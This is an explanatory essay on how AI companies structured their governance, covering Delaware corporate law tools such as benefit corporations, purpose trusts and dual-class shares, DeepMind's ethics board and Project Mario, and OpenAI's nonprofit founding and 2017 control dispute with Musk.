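# How successive AI labs designed their governance in response to earlier labs' failures

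## What can a company's legal structure do to restrain it?

Several leading artificial intelligence companies grew out of distrust of an earlier one. Their founders thought the earlier company had lost control of its mission, which was usually some version of developing powerful AI safely and for everyone's benefit. They chose legal structures they hoped would prevent the same failure. This kind of structure is called a governance design, and it consists of the legal and contractual rules that determine who can direct, stop or replace a company's leaders.

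Under all these designs, a lab still has to bring in outsiders, because building advanced AI costs far more than founders or donors can pay. Outsiders who supply something the lab cannot do without gain a say in what it does. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported, for example, that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

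Investors, suppliers and employees can all influence an AI company without a vote. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, explains that venture capital firms pay in instalments, so their leverage grows as a start-up's cash runs down, and a refusal from an existing backer tends to scare off new ones. Big technology companies can withhold computing power as well as cash, and deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital going into generative AI start-ups in 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls employees and suppliers who also hold a stake in future profits "superstakeholders", and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders but left this group free to push for profit. Weiss adds that even a perfectly public-spirited overseer may give in to such pressure if the company would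 otherwise fail and a less careful rival would take its place.

The history covers sixteen years. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders; in March 2019 it opened itself to investors under a capped profit rule, which limited each investor's return to a fixed multiple and sent the excess to the nonprofit. Former OpenAI staff set up Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 the company announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of trustees without a financial stake that would come to elect a majority of its directors. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, by then its chief executive, and within five days he was back: the board crisis. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, helped start Safe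 Superintelligence in 2024 as a product-free lab, one that says it will sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI put its business into a new kind of company under a charity's control in October 2025 (the 2025 restructuring), and Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

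### Boards, duties and votes

In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, stockholders own a corporation but a board of directors runs it. The board appoints the chief executive, supervises them and can dismiss them. Even a stockholder with most of the votes can only replace the directors, not give them orders, but the right to replace them still gives stockholders considerable influence. Explaining its own structure in 2023, Anthropic observed that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares, so directors' usual incentives all favour stockholders' returns.

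Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally in someone else's interest. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, they owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders. On the common reading of the law, directors may consider the public's interests only as a means of increasing stockholders' long-term wealth. But under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess informed directors who have no conflict of interest, and a director who holds back a risky product can usually argue that an accident would hurt the business. Weiss concludes that the danger of a lawsuit from greedy shareholders is overstated. If so, a founder who worries about investors should worry more about who picks the board than about the courts.

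A company can give some shares more votes than others, so a shareholder's voting power need not match their portion of the profits. Suppose a hypothetical company, Alder, has 1,000 shares, each entitled to an equal portion of the profits. Investors hold 900 Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder holds 100 Class B shares with twenty votes each. The founder gets 10% of the profits but has 2,000 of the 2,900 votes, or 69%. If Alder sells another 900 Class A shares to pay for computers, the founder's portion of the profits drops to about 5%, but the founder still has 53% of the votes. If Alder then sells 300 more, the founder loses the majority.

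Alder could instead have made Class B a single share that earns nothing and elects three of the five directors. Its holder would control the board without owning any of the business, and issuing new Class A shares would not weaken that right. If the founder held the share, the result would be founder control, meaning voting rights that let founders decide shareholder or board votes however much of the company they own. If a charity or trustees bound to Alder's mission held it, they would be a mission guardian, a person or body with power to put the mission ahead of investors' returns.

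### What each tool can compel

An advisory ethics board, like the one DeepMind's founders asked Google for, reviews plans and gives opinions but cannot force the company to do anything. Its members can object, resign or complain in public, but management decides what to show them and whether to listen, unless a contract provides otherwise.

Founders who sell their company can write a stronger restraint into the sale. The buyer promises to leave certain decisions to a named body, and the other side can sue if the buyer breaks the promise. The best-documented case is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a separate board whose independent directors would choose their own successors and have the final say over the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s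 Risk*, describe two quiet decades and then a rupture in July 2021, when the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the brand's Israeli licence would not continue. The next year Unilever undid that decision by giving the licensee everything it needed to keep selling there permanently. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

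Under nonprofit control, which OpenAI chose, a charity's board has the final say over a profit-making company. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its purposes. They can therefore dismiss the company's chief executive without asking investors, though they cannot force investors to keep funding the company or staff to stay. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that typically only fellow directors and the state attorney general can sue the directors. An attorney general, however, does not need to profit from the outcome. Public supervision also makes the arrangement hard to abandon. Fried and Reiter attribute the survival of OpenAI's guardians to its origin as a charity supervised by Delaware and California.

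A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. This legal form protects directors who want to put safety first, but it does much less to restrain those who don't, because of the details of Delaware law.

A company can use a purpose trust, rather than a charity, to guard its mission. Trustees ordinarily manage property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees do it badly, but a purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries. If Alder's single Class B share went into such a trust, the trustees could elect and remove three directors in pursuit of that aim, though they could not order those directors to cancel a product. With no beneficiaries to sue, someone else would have to oversee the trustees. At Anthropic, the company and groups of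 long-standing, sufficiently large stockholders can enforce the trust, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who acted as the company's lawyers on the design. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds this odd, with reason. Stockholders may well sue trustees who cost them money, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who approve something dangerous and profitable.

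Alder could also let its trustees veto specific decisions, such as the release of a new model. Start-ups routinely grant investors such vetoes, and Weiss points to a recent Delaware provision, section 122(18), that expressly lets a corporation agree by contract with its shareholders not to take specified actions without their consent. Weiss sees few legal barriers to using it for safety, but cautions that courts have yet to rule on such an arrangement and that other shareholders might challenge it as a breach of the directors' duties.

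Founder control limits only investors' power. It lets founders refuse a takeover or accept lower profits, but it also lets them abandon the mission without anyone's approval. Investors have come to accept founder control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes a complete separation of votes from money, in which one share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. A holding company of the seven co-founders owns that share.

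### Who can enforce a PBC's purpose in Delaware

Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, and the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or plan to be soon. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. They must report to stockholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted that benefit, but they need not publish the report unless the charter or bylaws require it.

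Members of the public, including customers and neighbours, cannot sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in that benefit. Only stockholders can sue, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. In a private company worth $100 billion, they would need $2 billion of shares. If the company were listed, they would need only $2 million, which a modest fund could manage.

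A plaintiff who clears that hurdle must still overcome a safe harbour, under which directors satisfy their duties if their decision was informed, free of personal interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Stockholders, who hold the right to sue, also have little reason to use it, because they lose money when a company puts its mission before profit. Weiss notes that venture capital firms in particular hardly ever sue founders, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals. Weiss found no report of a Delaware suit to enforce a PBC's mission.

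The first ruling on the duties of PBC directors, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), does not really change this, since the plaintiffs objected to the price. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash in early 2025. Two funds that already held $108.9 million of its debt and about a quarter of its stock offered new financing on terms that would let them convert their loans into roughly 85% of the company. A committee of independent directors agreed. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not looked properly for a better offer. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), their complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what type of company MPower was. The court dismissed the case under the safe harbour in July 2026.

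The court's reasoning matters more for AI labs than the result. It held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price when they sell control, which gives a board solid grounds to reject a high bid for the sake of the mission. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the decision as significant protection for boards that act with care. Simmerman also worked on Anthropic's Trust. But the court also expected a plaintiff to show that directors had failed to inform themselves about all three of the interests they must balance. Morrison Foerster infers that a director might defend against such a claim by showing attention to any one of them, although it advises boards to document all three. If that inference is right, a board that had considered only profits might have a defence against a stockholder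 who sued on behalf of the mission.

In *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, Joo (2026) agrees with the law professor Michael Dorff that benefit corporation statutes are "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools", but is less optimistic about what this implies. A company can also change its stated purpose. Anthropic's 2021 charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; Willison (2026) found that later versions, up to 2024, refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. That rewording looks harmless, but a company can go further and drop the benefit corporation form altogether. Delaware made this easier in August 2020, as Fisch and Solomon (2021) note in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*.

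### Four tests of whether a design held

A rule can lose its effect even if it is never repealed. If Alder's trust elects three of the company's five directors and the company later enlarges the board to nine, the trust still elects three directors but no longer elects a majority.

A legal power that has never been used against a company's commercial interest or its leaders is untested, but not necessarily ineffective. A guardian who has never objected may be overseeing a well-run company or may be powerless, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The possibility of a veto might also restrain leaders without leaving any trace.

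One test of a guardian's strength is whether its decisions last. Ben & Jerry's directors used their power against the wishes of their owner, Unilever, which reversed the effect within about a year. A decision that lasts may still be a bad one, so this test doesn't measure a guardian's judgement. Critics mostly fear that guardians will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much, hurting both investors and their own cause. Weiss doubts that outsiders will always spot a technical danger sooner than the people who built the system.

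A legal check is weaker if the people it restrains can rewrite it or choose who holds its powers. Founder control fails this test as a check on founders, since they hold the votes. A trust does better, though less so if the company picks the first trustees or if there is an investor override, a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders change or end the trust's powers. There is still a respectable case for an override, because a rule that nobody can change also preserves any mistakes in it. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for including one in 2023, saying that the Trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such things right the first time.

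## What did DeepMind's founders ask of Google, and what did they get?

DeepMind's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person, and they did not want a buyer to have sole control of it. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders set two conditions: an ethics and safety board would oversee the technology, and nobody would use it for military purposes.

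### The terms of the sale

Google confirmed the purchase but not the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), an AFP news report, cited estimates of $400 million to $500 million. Later sources give higher figures. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 investigation in The Economist's magazine *1843*, puts the price at $600 million. *Mustafa Suleyman*, Edge's biographical note on one of the founders, puts it at $650 million.

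*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis turned down Facebook's offer, which was larger than Google's, because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google's founders believed AI mattered more, and Google could credibly promise the computing power that DeepMind's research needed. Elon Musk, an investor in DeepMind, also tried to buy it and failed.

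Accounts differ on how free the founders were to refuse every buyer. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby writes that money was getting uncomfortably tight and that Peter Thiel, the main early backer, had stopped investing more by late 2012. Both may be right, since a company can have enough cash to pay its staff but not enough to buy the computers it expects to need. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating. He wanted DeepMind to remain a separate entity that could use Google's money and computers without giving up control.

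Most of what is public about the written terms comes from one anonymous source, whom Hodson describes as familiar with the transaction. According to this source, Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted, before the acquisition. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might be created, and stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

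If that account is accurate, the founders got a contractual right over the asset they cared about most, which is much more than an advisory board. But the right depended on a program counting as AGI, and it might never be clear that one did. Someone has to decide when a program qualifies, and neither the definition nor the person who applies it is public. Until that decision, the panel would have had nothing to control, however much useful and risky technology DeepMind handed to Google.

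It is also unclear who could enforce the contract. DeepMind became a wholly owned subsidiary of the company it had contracted with, and a parent can ordinarily replace a subsidiary's directors and have the new ones waive the subsidiary's claims. Ben & Jerry's had a similar bargain with Unilever, but its independent directors chose their own successors. The promise to DeepMind would be much safer if the founders or some outside body could sue in their own names, but it is not known whether they could.

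The military condition is even less well documented. No published contract contains it, and the public learned of it mainly from Hassabis. The BBC's *Newsnight* discussed it in October 2014, and one of the guests later posted a transcript, *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)* (2014). The guest disliked the suggestion that AI was acceptable so long as the military did not have it. According to a note in the transcript, Hassabis had spoken of the US military in particular, which would be a narrower promise than a ban on all military use.

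### A board without public members

Nine months after the sale, the presenter on that programme described the ethics panel as something Google had promised to set up. 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* also described setting up the board as still under way in 2014. At a conference in June 2015, someone asked Suleyman who was on the board. According to Business Insider's *Google*, he answered, "We will make it public in due course." Google and DeepMind still had not named the members when Hodson's article appeared almost four years later.

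It is reasonable to keep a list of board members private for a while, since members might speak more freely and lobbyists would have a harder time finding them. But secrecy took away most of what an ethics board can do when management ignores it. Anonymous members cannot resign in public, and outsiders cannot judge whether they are independent.

The board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended as outside guests and heard DeepMind's leaders describe their plans. Hassabis then hoped that the best AI researchers would work on a single careful project, which people around him sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. A board of eminent outsiders suited that idea. Four months later, Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI, a rival lab. According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed they had come as trusted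 guests and then used what they heard against him.

The board understandably accomplished nothing after that. DeepMind had wanted overseers who understood AI and were rich or eminent enough not to need Google's favour, but such people were also unusually able to start a competitor. Directors of an ordinary company have a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to exploit for themselves what they learn in the boardroom, whereas advisers owe only what they have agreed to. DeepMind might have found less ambitious members or bound them with stricter agreements, but Google now had a good argument against admitting any outsiders.

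In 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise on its AI work, with eight members who were to meet four times that year. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported that Google scrapped the council after little more than a week because of a dispute over some of its members. The council had no connection with DeepMind's board, but anyone at Google who doubted that outside overseers could work had now seen two attempts go badly.

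### Project Mario

Google reorganised under a holding company, Alphabet, in 2015, and DeepMind's leaders began to seek more independence within the group, an effort they called Project Mario. Their central proposal was a new nine-member governing board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

On a board like that, neither side has a majority. A decision needs five votes, so if the DeepMind and Alphabet members each vote as a bloc, whichever side persuades two of the three independents wins. Control therefore depends on who chooses the independents, how long they serve and who can remove them. If Alphabet could pick even two of them, it would have a dependable majority of five. If the independents chose their own successors, as at Ben & Jerry's, Alphabet would own and fund a company that it could not direct without outside agreement.

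Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, turned the founders down in January 2017, but DeepMind's leaders kept trying. Their later proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarised reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The founders argued for the nonprofit form on the grounds that technology this powerful needed something other than ordinary corporate control, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. They also reportedly had an exit option worth $1 billion.

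That $1 billion would have covered less than three years of DeepMind's losses at the 2017 rate, using the exchange rate of the time. Hodson reports that the company lost £282 million that year and spent £200 million on staff. It billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, but an independent DeepMind could not have counted on Alphabet remaining a customer or supplying computers on the same terms. The founders had sold the company to get Google's resources, and their need for those resources was now the main reason they could not easily leave.

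Their staff did give the founders another source of strength. Many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his research programme than to Google, and Google had good reason to want them at DeepMind rather than at Facebook or Apple. Hodson thought this loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power over his only shareholder. That power was hard to use, because a threat to leave with the staff works only if the staff will go, and they had pay to lose. The founders and early employees were still waiting for money from the 2014 sale, and a source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with theirs.

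Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Analytics India Magazine reported two years of negotiation, but the effort had continued for more than four years after Pichai's first refusal. The founders had asked for a check on Google in 2014, but Singh reports that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would now review DeepMind's work.

Google had reasons not to agree to Project Mario. It had bought all of DeepMind from willing sellers and then covered losses that few other owners would have tolerated. The project would have required it to keep funding DeepMind while giving up the power to decide what the money was for. The business judgment rule would probably have protected Alphabet's directors if they had agreed, but it gave them no reason to do so. DeepMind's research was also becoming useful to the rest of the business. DeepMind supplied WaveNet speech technology and features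 for Android phones, and it said in 2016 that its algorithms had cut the energy bill for Google's data centres by 40%, though some insiders thought that figure overblown.

Hodson found in 2019 that Google had so far interfered little with DeepMind's research. A sceptic could fairly ask what problem the new board would solve, and whether nine people, three of them chosen for their independence and answerable to nobody in particular, would make better decisions than a listed company with regulators and a reputation to protect. The founders would reply that Google's restraint offers little protection if Google can abandon it at any time. I think that is right, and that Google was also entitled to say no.

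The founders spent years bargaining for a new structure, which also suggests that the 2014 Ethics and Safety Review Agreement was inadequate. They would have had little reason to keep bargaining if they believed the agreement gave them solid control of AGI. Perhaps they worried about everything DeepMind might build before AGI, or perhaps they doubted that the agreement would hold against an owner determined to get round it.

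### What happened to DeepMind Health

Google took over DeepMind Health while the talks were continuing. Suleyman had set it up in February 2016 to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the work needed sensitive hospital records, he also appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known figures from British health care and technology.

One panel member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it as more radical than what Bracken had wanted, because members owed no duty of confidentiality and could speak freely in public. Huppert had a point, and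 DeepMind's secret Ethics Board lacked that freedom. But if the account of Suleyman is true, a founder who wanted binding oversight of Google would not accept it for his own division.

In November 2018 Google announced a health division, and five days later news came that DeepMind Health would become part of it. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services, and many people saw the move as a broken promise. DeepMind replied that no hospital contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. This requirement did restrain Google, because the hospitals were independent of it and it could not rewrite their contracts alone. The panel could criticise the transfer but had no power to stop it.

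### From separate lab to Google's main AI unit

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. Hassabis did not resist the more competitive mood, and told Mallaby "This is wartime" about five months after ChatGPT came out.

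Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which arguably served his original purpose better than independence would have. A separate DeepMind could have kept its own research safe, but Google Brain could still have built whatever Google liked. As head of both, Hassabis had a say over nearly all of Google's advanced AI. But he held this influence as an employee, and Pichai could reassign him. The 2014 terms had at least tried to give control to a panel, regardless of who managed the lab.

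The military promise weakened in a similar way. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. The pledge covered all of Google, so it applied more broadly than anything DeepMind's founders had negotiated. But it was not an agreement with anyone, so Google could withdraw it unilaterally, and did so in February 2025. Hassabis signed the post explaining the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together, including on national security.

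That is a serious argument, and many people who once opposed military AI now accept it. A person may also change their mind in eleven years. But the founder most associated with the condition was by then a senior executive of the company it was supposed to bind, which matters for the design of the 2014 sale. In 2026 Google made an agreement with the US Department of War, and Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over it. Turner had no vote on the agreement and no contract under which to challenge it, so resignation was the strongest step available.

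Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to lead the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai. Hassabis now has an advisory role. The announcement did not give him the power to dismiss Kavukcuoglu, although the title of chair suggests a board that can dismiss a chief executive.

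Sources disagree about how much this changed. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported the move alongside a delayed Gemini model, the loss of several leading researchers to competitors and a wave of staff discontent. Nolan's (2026) *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* likewise treated it as part of a wider crisis at the lab. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought it meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the unit from day to day. Hassabis's own message to staff supports Peers on this point, saying that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". If Peers is right, Hassabis's practical control ended some time before he gave up his title.

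### DeepMind against the four tests

The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement may still be in force, since neither company has announced its end, but it has probably lost much of its effect. It concerned the core technology of a separate DeepMind, and the people who build Gemini now come from both DeepMind and the old Google Brain. Because of that merger, Google could argue, without amending the agreement, that it doesn't cover their joint work, though a lawyer could argue that it does.

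The Ethics Board is not publicly known to have blocked any Google product, contract or reorganisation. The most likely explanation is that the board was weak, given the founders' long search for a replacement and the way Google absorbed DeepMind Health. No decision by the board is known, so nobody can say whether one would have lasted. The closest substitute for such a decision is the military condition, which may have kept DeepMind's work away from armed forces for several years, but did not prevent Google from dropping its weapons pledge or making the 2026 agreement.

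The greatest weakness of DeepMind's arrangement was that Google could change it. Google owned the company, covered its losses, decided who ran it and, by 2021, supplied most of the people who reviewed its work. The founders' seats on the Ethics Board did not solve this, because the founders worked for Google too. Project Mario would have put three independent people between Google and DeepMind, but Google had no obligation to accept them after it bought the company.

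## Why was OpenAI founded as a nonprofit, and how did it then cap profits?

OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, in a lab that nobody could own. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be good if Google did not develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while the people building it would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Tech Emails, an online archive, lists the email among the exhibits from the two men's 2026 trial.

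Musk accepted a fuller version of the plan on 24 June. Two months later, at SpaceX, he hosted the only known meeting of DeepMind's failed ethics board. Hassabis therefore had some reason to feel misled, but Musk did not get the idea of a rival lab from that meeting, since he had already accepted the plan.

The founders feared one person or company controlling AGI more than Google's pursuit of profit. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2017 that they shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They gave no evidence that Hassabis wanted one. Hassabis was himself trying to loosen Google's control over DeepMind at the time, but that is unlikely to have reassured Musk,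 who distrusted both.

A charity seemed a good answer because it has no shares, so nobody could buy OpenAI as Google had bought DeepMind, and no shareholder could replace its directors. In *Introducing OpenAI* (11 December 2015), OpenAI announced that it would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", encourage its researchers to publish their work, and share any patents with the world.

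But becoming a charity did not lower the cost of computers, which had helped persuade DeepMind's founders to sell. OpenAI announced that backers had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Musk had pushed for that figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. By OpenAI's count, it received only about $130 million, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. OpenAI said Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024).

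### Rules the founders discussed before the launch

Altman's June 2015 plan for OpenAI put five people in charge: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant in difficult cases. The head of the research team would probably not be one of them. Researchers would receive salaries and shares in Y Combinator's portfolio, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. By 2019, however, Altman was both chief executive and a director, and employees held claims on OpenAI's own profits.

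Under a second plan, made in November, Altman, Musk and Sutskever would form the board of a Delaware nonprofit and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Of the founders' ideas, this one dealt most directly with releases, because management would have had to ask the directors first. Directors who can only dismiss a chief executive have to find out about a dangerous release and then act in time.

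The emails do not show whether the consent rule reached the bylaws. The planned board was not formed, at least at first. The Economist found that the earliest tax filings, from 2016, listed three directors: Altman, Musk and Chris Clark, an OpenAI employee. It is unclear who chose them. The January 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove directors, so the board answered only to itself, which protected it from both investors and critics of its performance.

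Musk doubted the November plan before the launch, replying that Y Combinator stock muddied people's incentives and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, after Musk sued it for abandoning the nonprofit form.

### The 2017 dispute over control

By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had concluded that progress depended on the size and speed of experiments, and therefore on computing power. In July he asked for OpenAI's cluster to grow from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000. They would cost $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year, which donors could cover. But spending would then have to rise exponentially, and Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion, more than seventy times what the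 nonprofit raised in donations. Even that estimate was much too low by later standards, given the $417 billion of leases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

By July, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right form. Brockman proposed that OpenAI be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unspecified later date. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others it was time for the next step.

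The founders could not agree on who would control the new company. Altman discussed an equal split of shares among himself, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, but Musk rejected it, as Lopatto (2026) reported from Brockman's trial testimony. Brockman testified that Musk wanted unilateral control, and that he also wanted a large stake, partly because he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. Musk also stopped his quarterly donations during the talks. A donor who supplies much of a charity's money can pressure it much as a large shareholder can pressure a company.

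According to the September 2017 messages, Musk's terms included 50% to 60% of the shares and the chief executive job. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members. On a board of sixteen, his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes.

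However, the rule for adding directors required the agreement of all but one of the existing members. On a board of seven, six would have to agree, so any two of Musk's four appointees could block every new director and preserve his majority indefinitely. Musk may well have meant to give up control later, as he promised, but his proposal left that decision to him.

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he now intended. They rejected Musk's argument that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why he cared so much about being chief executive when his stated reasons kept changing. They admitted that they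 had not pushed harder on control because they expected to profit from their shares.

Musk answered within minutes that he had had enough. He said they could either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would give no more money until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

### Two accounts of why Musk left

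Musk argued in his lawsuit that he had funded a charity and the others had turned it into a business. According to the judge's summary in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he said he had given about $38 million on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* adds his claim that Altman and Brockman pressed him in 2017 and 2018 to accept a moneymaking venture with shareholders.

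Musk's best evidence was Brockman's private journal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* quotes Brockman writing in 2017 that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon". That November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "B-corp", the founders' loose name for a public benefit corporation. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him, and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Less than three months later, Brockman emailed Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

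OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts and gives a different account. In a September 2017 call, Musk himself discussed moving from a nonprofit to a B-corp or an ordinary corporation, with the nonprofit surviving in some form, and on 15 September his wealth manager registered a PBC for the purpose. After the talks failed, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising to stay for a time and agreeing not to recruit one another's staff. OpenAI explains the journal by saying that the two men thought it would be dishonest to accept these terms and later create a for-profit anyway, so they never accepted them.

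The documents support OpenAI's main point that Musk had no objection in principle to a for-profit OpenAI in 2017. They also weaken his claim about open source. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to AGI, and that "open" meant everyone would enjoy the benefits. Musk replied "Yup". But Musk's agreement to a for-profit he would control did not extend to one he wouldn't, and the journal suggests that Brockman knew this.

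OpenAI kept looking for money that winter. One idea was to raise $10 billion by selling digital tokens to the public. Musk supported this at first but then said it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and members of the safety team also had concerns. Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not hope to match Google's spending and should use Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk agreed. This would have made OpenAI a lab inside a listed company, as DeepMind was. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected the previous September, during talk of buying a chip company through Tesla, that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission.

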